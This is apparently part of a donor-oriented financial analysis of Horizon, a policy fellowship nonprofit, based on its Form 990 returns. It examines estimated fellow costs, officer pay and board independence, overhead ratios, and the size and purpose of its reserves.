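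The advertised pay also allows a rough estimate of a cohort's cost. In an early 2026 job advert, Horizon called that year's cohort of 35 its largest yet. If all 35 are full fellows who serve for 12 months and receive the whole package of $113,000 in pay and $21,000 in extras, each fellow costs $134,000 and the cohort costs $4.69 million.

Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high. The cohort may include junior fellows, each of whom would cost $38,000 less over a full year, and not everyone will need to relocate. Horizon's cost also falls if an agency reimburses part of a fellow's pay. But the estimate leaves out payroll taxes, the ten weeks of training, the staff who run the program, and earlier fellows who stay for a second year.

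For comparison, Horizon spent $5.24 million in total in 2024, when its cohorts were smaller. By early 2026 it had placed at least 65 fellows over three cohorts, or about 22 a year, not counting the 15 whom Open Philanthropy funded in 2022. At $134,000 each, 22 fellows would cost $2.9 million, or 56% of the 2024 total. The true amount could be lower, because pay was lower in 2024, or higher, because this estimate leaves out second-year fellows.

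Fellows were plausibly Horizon's largest expense in 2024, even though grants to organizations had almost disappeared. The 2026 cohort should raise spending well above the 2024 level, but with a summer start, the cost of its first year will be split between the 2026 and 2027 returns.

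## Judging officer pay, overheads and reserves

Part VII of Form 990 lists officers by name, so the founders' pay is much easier to establish than the fellows'. Remco Zwetsloot, the executive director, and Joan Gass, the managing director and treasurer, received identical amounts each year:

| Year | Pay of each founder | Benefits and deferred pay of each (Part VII, column F) | Both founders' pay as a share of Horizon's spending |
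|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $33,750 | $0 | 30.4% |
| 2023 | $135,692 | Not on the data sites | 6.4% |
| 2024 | $175,000 | Not on the data sites | 6.7% |

The pay figures come from Siviq for 2022, Charity Navigator for 2023 and Grantable for 2024.

The 2022 figure is almost certainly three months' pay at a yearly salary of $135,000, since it is exactly a quarter of that amount. Part-time work is an unlikely explanation, because Horizon reported a 40-hour week for both founders. Comparing the 2022 and 2024 figures directly would suggest a fivefold raise, but the annual rate rose by about 30%.

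Nearly all of that increase came in 2024. Horizon's spending grew by 24% that year, so the founders' share of it barely changed.

Employing them probably cost more than these amounts. Charity Navigator notes that its figures leave out nontaxable benefits and deferred pay, such as health insurance and some retirement contributions. Horizon reported neither for 2022. For 2024, readers can check Schedule J, which separates salary from bonuses, retirement contributions and other benefits. The 2023 return needed a Schedule J only if benefits of more than $14,308 took a founder's total above $150,000. Lucido labels its 2023 pay data "Schedule J", but that may just be the site's standard heading.

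Four other members of Horizon's staff appear in Part VII for 2024, all working full time:

| Title | Pay in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Senior advisor | $125,000 |
| Director of programs and events | $116,000 |
| Senior program director | $104,542 |
| Director of talent | $103,747 |

Pay at Horizon was fairly flat. Each founder earned 1.4 times as much as the senior advisor, and the one fellow on the list earned more than three of these four managers. Horizon now advertises $190,000 for senior fellows, which is more than either founder made in 2024.

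### How the board set the founders' pay

On its 2022 return, Horizon answered "yes" to line 15 of Part VI, reporting that independent people had reviewed and approved its top officers' pay, using data on comparable jobs, and had recorded their reasons at the time. Under tax regulations, pay is presumed reasonable if people without a conflict of interest follow these steps, unless the IRS can rebut that presumption.

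Horizon wrote on Schedule O that a sub-committee of its board looks at what executive directors earn at Washington nonprofits with "similar income levels", and that the sub-committee had found its own executive director's pay was in the bottom 25 percent.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds. The board's only voting members in 2022 were the two founders and the unpaid secretary, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Horizon counted one of the three as independent, which must have been Toner, since paid employees don't qualify. If the sub-committee consisted of directors and excluded both founders, Toner was its only member. The founders could have reviewed each other's salaries, but that would hardly have been independent, since they earned the same amount.

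The ranking also depends on what "similar income" means. Horizon took in $11.9 million in 2022 and spent $222,005. Most nonprofits that raise $12 million a year run much bigger operations and tend to pay their directors more, so a comparison by revenue would have made Horizon's salary look low. Horizon did not name the organizations in its comparison or give the salary at the 25th percentile.

It also did not rank Gass's pay, although fundsforNGOs now describes the two founders as co-executive directors. A nonprofit with one chief executive on $175,000 and a lower-paid deputy would spend less on its leadership than Horizon, so the founders' combined $350,000 is the better number to compare.

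It is unclear whether $175,000 is still in the bottom quarter. The data sites don't reproduce the explanation for 2023 or 2024, so readers would have to check Schedule O to see whether Horizon repeated the claim. If the board believed the claim in 2023, that would have been a good reason for the 2024 raise. Schedule J has a checklist of methods for setting the top executive's pay, including a compensation committee, an outside consultant and a pay survey.

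Candid's annual compensation report would be a reasonable independent check on Horizon's officer pay, because it sorts executive pay by budget and metropolitan area. Horizon's 2024 spending of $5.2 million is a better measure of its budget for this comparison than its revenue of $13.1 million.

### Who was on the board

The board has grown since 2022. Lucido counts five unpaid people on the 2023 return, including Toner, who left that November. In 2024 the unpaid members were Nick Allardice, Caroline Mehl, Andrew Weber and the new secretary, Josh Wentzel, whom Charity Navigator calls John. Each worked about an hour a week.

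If both founders kept their votes, the board probably had six voting members at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and at most four of them were independent. Four would be a majority, whereas only one in three was independent in 2022. The official counts are on lines 1a and 1b of Part VI.

Cause IQ also names Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, as a board member, but he is not on Grantable's list for 2024. He may have been one of the unpaid people in 2023 whom Charity Navigator's shorter list leaves out, or he may have belonged to Horizon's advisory board, whose members have no vote and are not normally listed in Part VII.

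"Independent" has a narrow meaning on this form. It excludes directors who are paid by the organization or have certain financial dealings with it, or whose relatives are or do. A major donor or an old colleague of the founders can still count as independent. The number is therefore some evidence of who could review the founders' pay, but very little evidence of Horizon's independence from its funders.

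### Program, management and fundraising costs

In 2022 Horizon classified 80.6% of its spending as program costs, 17.7% as management and 1.7% as fundraising. The 2023 and 2024 splits are in Part IX, line 25, columns B to D, which the data sites leave out.

The 2022 percentages are weak evidence of how efficiently Horizon runs, partly because they depend on how it classified three months of work by its two founders. Horizon assigned 87.5% of the founders' pay to programs, 7.5% to management and 5% to fundraising, and divided their payroll taxes the same way. These round percentages look like an estimate rather than a tally from detailed timesheets. Founders of a new organization might easily spend half their time on administration. If Horizon had assigned only 50% of their pay and payroll taxes to programs, the program share of all spending would have fallen to 68%.

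Accounting fees alone could also change the result. They were $11,000, or 28% of management costs, and a much larger organization might not pay much more.

The reported fundraising cost consisted entirely of that 5% of the founders' pay and payroll taxes. On paper, Horizon spent $3,668 to raise $11.9 million, or about three cents for every $100. No charity can expect to sustain that ratio, and Horizon achieved it only because the organization that had incubated the fellowship also arranged nearly all of the money.

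The program share of spending should be higher in 2023 because Horizon had begun paying for fellows. Even if management and fundraising costs had grown tenfold between 2022 and 2024, they would have been only 8% of spending in 2024. A rise in the program share would mostly reflect the fellows' pay.

Comparing 2023 with 2024 will take care too. Horizon's grants to other organizations count entirely as program costs, even if the recipients spent some of the money on administration. When Horizon pays fellows itself, the cost of that administration may appear under its own management costs. The ratio could therefore get worse even if the fellowship's real overhead doesn't increase.

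Charity Navigator had not rated Horizon because only two years of electronic returns were available. Charity Navigator's financial score uses three-year averages for some measures. Such averages are better calculated from three-year dollar totals than from the yearly percentages, because averaging the percentages would give 2022 as much weight as 2024, when Horizon spent 24 times as much.

### How large the reserves are

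| End of year | Surplus for the year | Net assets | Years of that year's spending | Years of the next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,715,985 | $11,715,985 | 52.8 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | $136,434 | $11,876,590 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | $7,847,959 | $19,945,170 | 3.8 | Needs the 2025 return |

The last column is more useful for a growing organization, since reserves pay for future costs. If Horizon's spending kept growing by 24% a year and no new money came in, the reserves at the end of 2024 would last about two and a half years.

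Almost all of the surplus comes from 2022 and 2024, when the Good Ventures grant and the large gifts through donor-advised funds arrived. Siviq puts Horizon's 2024 surplus, 60% of revenue, at the 92nd percentile among charities in its $10 million to $25 million group. But the margin was 3% in 2023, and a single year's margin is a poor measure for an organization with such uneven income.

The three surpluses add up to $19,700,378, which is $244,792 less than net assets at the end of 2024. The gap probably comes from gains on unsold investments, which should be on line 5 of Part XI. An amount on line 8 would instead mean that Horizon had corrected an earlier year's accounts. The gap is only 1.2% of net assets.

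A bigger uncertainty is how much of the money Horizon can spend freely. None of it had donor restrictions at the end of 2022. For later years, the unrestricted amount is on line 27 of Part X and the restricted amount is on line 28, but the data sites don't include either figure.

The stated purposes of the 2024 grants don't show whether the money was restricted. Grantable lists the purpose of Vanguard Charitable's $3.4 million as the recipient's exempt purpose, which sounds unrestricted, but it labels National Philanthropic Trust's $7.5 million only "health". Even a gift for general support can count as restricted if the donor meant it for a later year.

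Part X also lists the assets by type. If some of the $20 million is promised gifts, Horizon can't spend that money until the donors pay.

### What the reserves could be for

The best argument for large reserves is that people who leave a job for a two-year Horizon fellowship need to know that the money will last.

At the end of 2024, Horizon needed roughly $11.8 million, or 59% of its reserves, to fund its current fellows and the 2025 cohort. This uses the earlier estimates of 22 fellows per cohort and $134,000 per fellow each year, and assumes that everyone stays for two years. Fellows who started in mid-2023 had half a year left to fund, and those who started in mid-2024 had a year and a half. Horizon was probably also choosing the 2025 cohort around then, which would need two full years. The total is equivalent to funding one cohort for four years.

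This estimate is closer to a maximum than a best guess, since some fellows leave after a year, though it leaves out Horizon's own staff. Almost none of these commitments can be on the balance sheet, because Horizon reported total liabilities of only $79,791. That is normal if fellows earn their pay as they work, but it means net assets overstate how much Horizon is free to spend.

Unstable income is another reason to save. Contributions fell by two-thirds in 2023 and did not cover that year's expenses. Horizon ended the year with a surplus only because of its investment income, which covered about a tenth of its spending. Zwetsloot says Horizon turns down donors who want to influence policy through the fellowship, and reserves make that easier to do.

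These are good reasons to hold perhaps two or three years of spending, but they don't obviously justify adding nearly $8 million to its reserves in 2024. By the end of that year Horizon had spent $9.7 million in total, less than the $11.8 million Good Ventures gave it at the start, so in effect it had saved everything other donors had given.

A sceptical donor would therefore ask what another gift would change. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends Horizon partly because it considers the work "highly scalable", meaning that more funding can produce more impact. Its page does not mention the reserves. In 2024 Horizon's spending rose by $1.0 million, and it received about $7.3 million more in contributions than it spent, so money probably did not limit its growth that year. Shortages of staff time, suitable applicants or willing hosts are more likely constraints.

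The answer may have changed since, and Horizon may have raised the money in 2024 for its larger 2026 cohort. A donor could ask for the board's reserve target and the budget for the next two years, neither of which Form 990 requires.

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates charities, recommends that a charity's unrestricted net assets available for use be no more than three times the higher of its past year's expenses and its current year's budget. If all of Horizon's net assets were unrestricted, they would be above the limit based on its 2024 expenses, which is $15.7 million. They would still be within the limit based on its 2025 budget if that budget was at least $6.65 million, 27% above its 2024 spending. Horizon grew only slightly more slowly than that the year before, so it was near the limit.

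Cause IQ listed Horizon's California charity registration as "delinquent" on March 5, 2025, a status that barred it from soliciting donations in the state. A missed form or fee can cause this, and Horizon may have fixed it since. Donors can check the current status in the state attorney general's online registry, under number CT0297141.

A donor should also expect audited accounts from an organization with $20 million on hand. For 2022, Horizon had an accountant compile or review its financial statements, which involves much less checking than an audit. Line 2b of Part XII in the later returns shows whether it has since had an audit.
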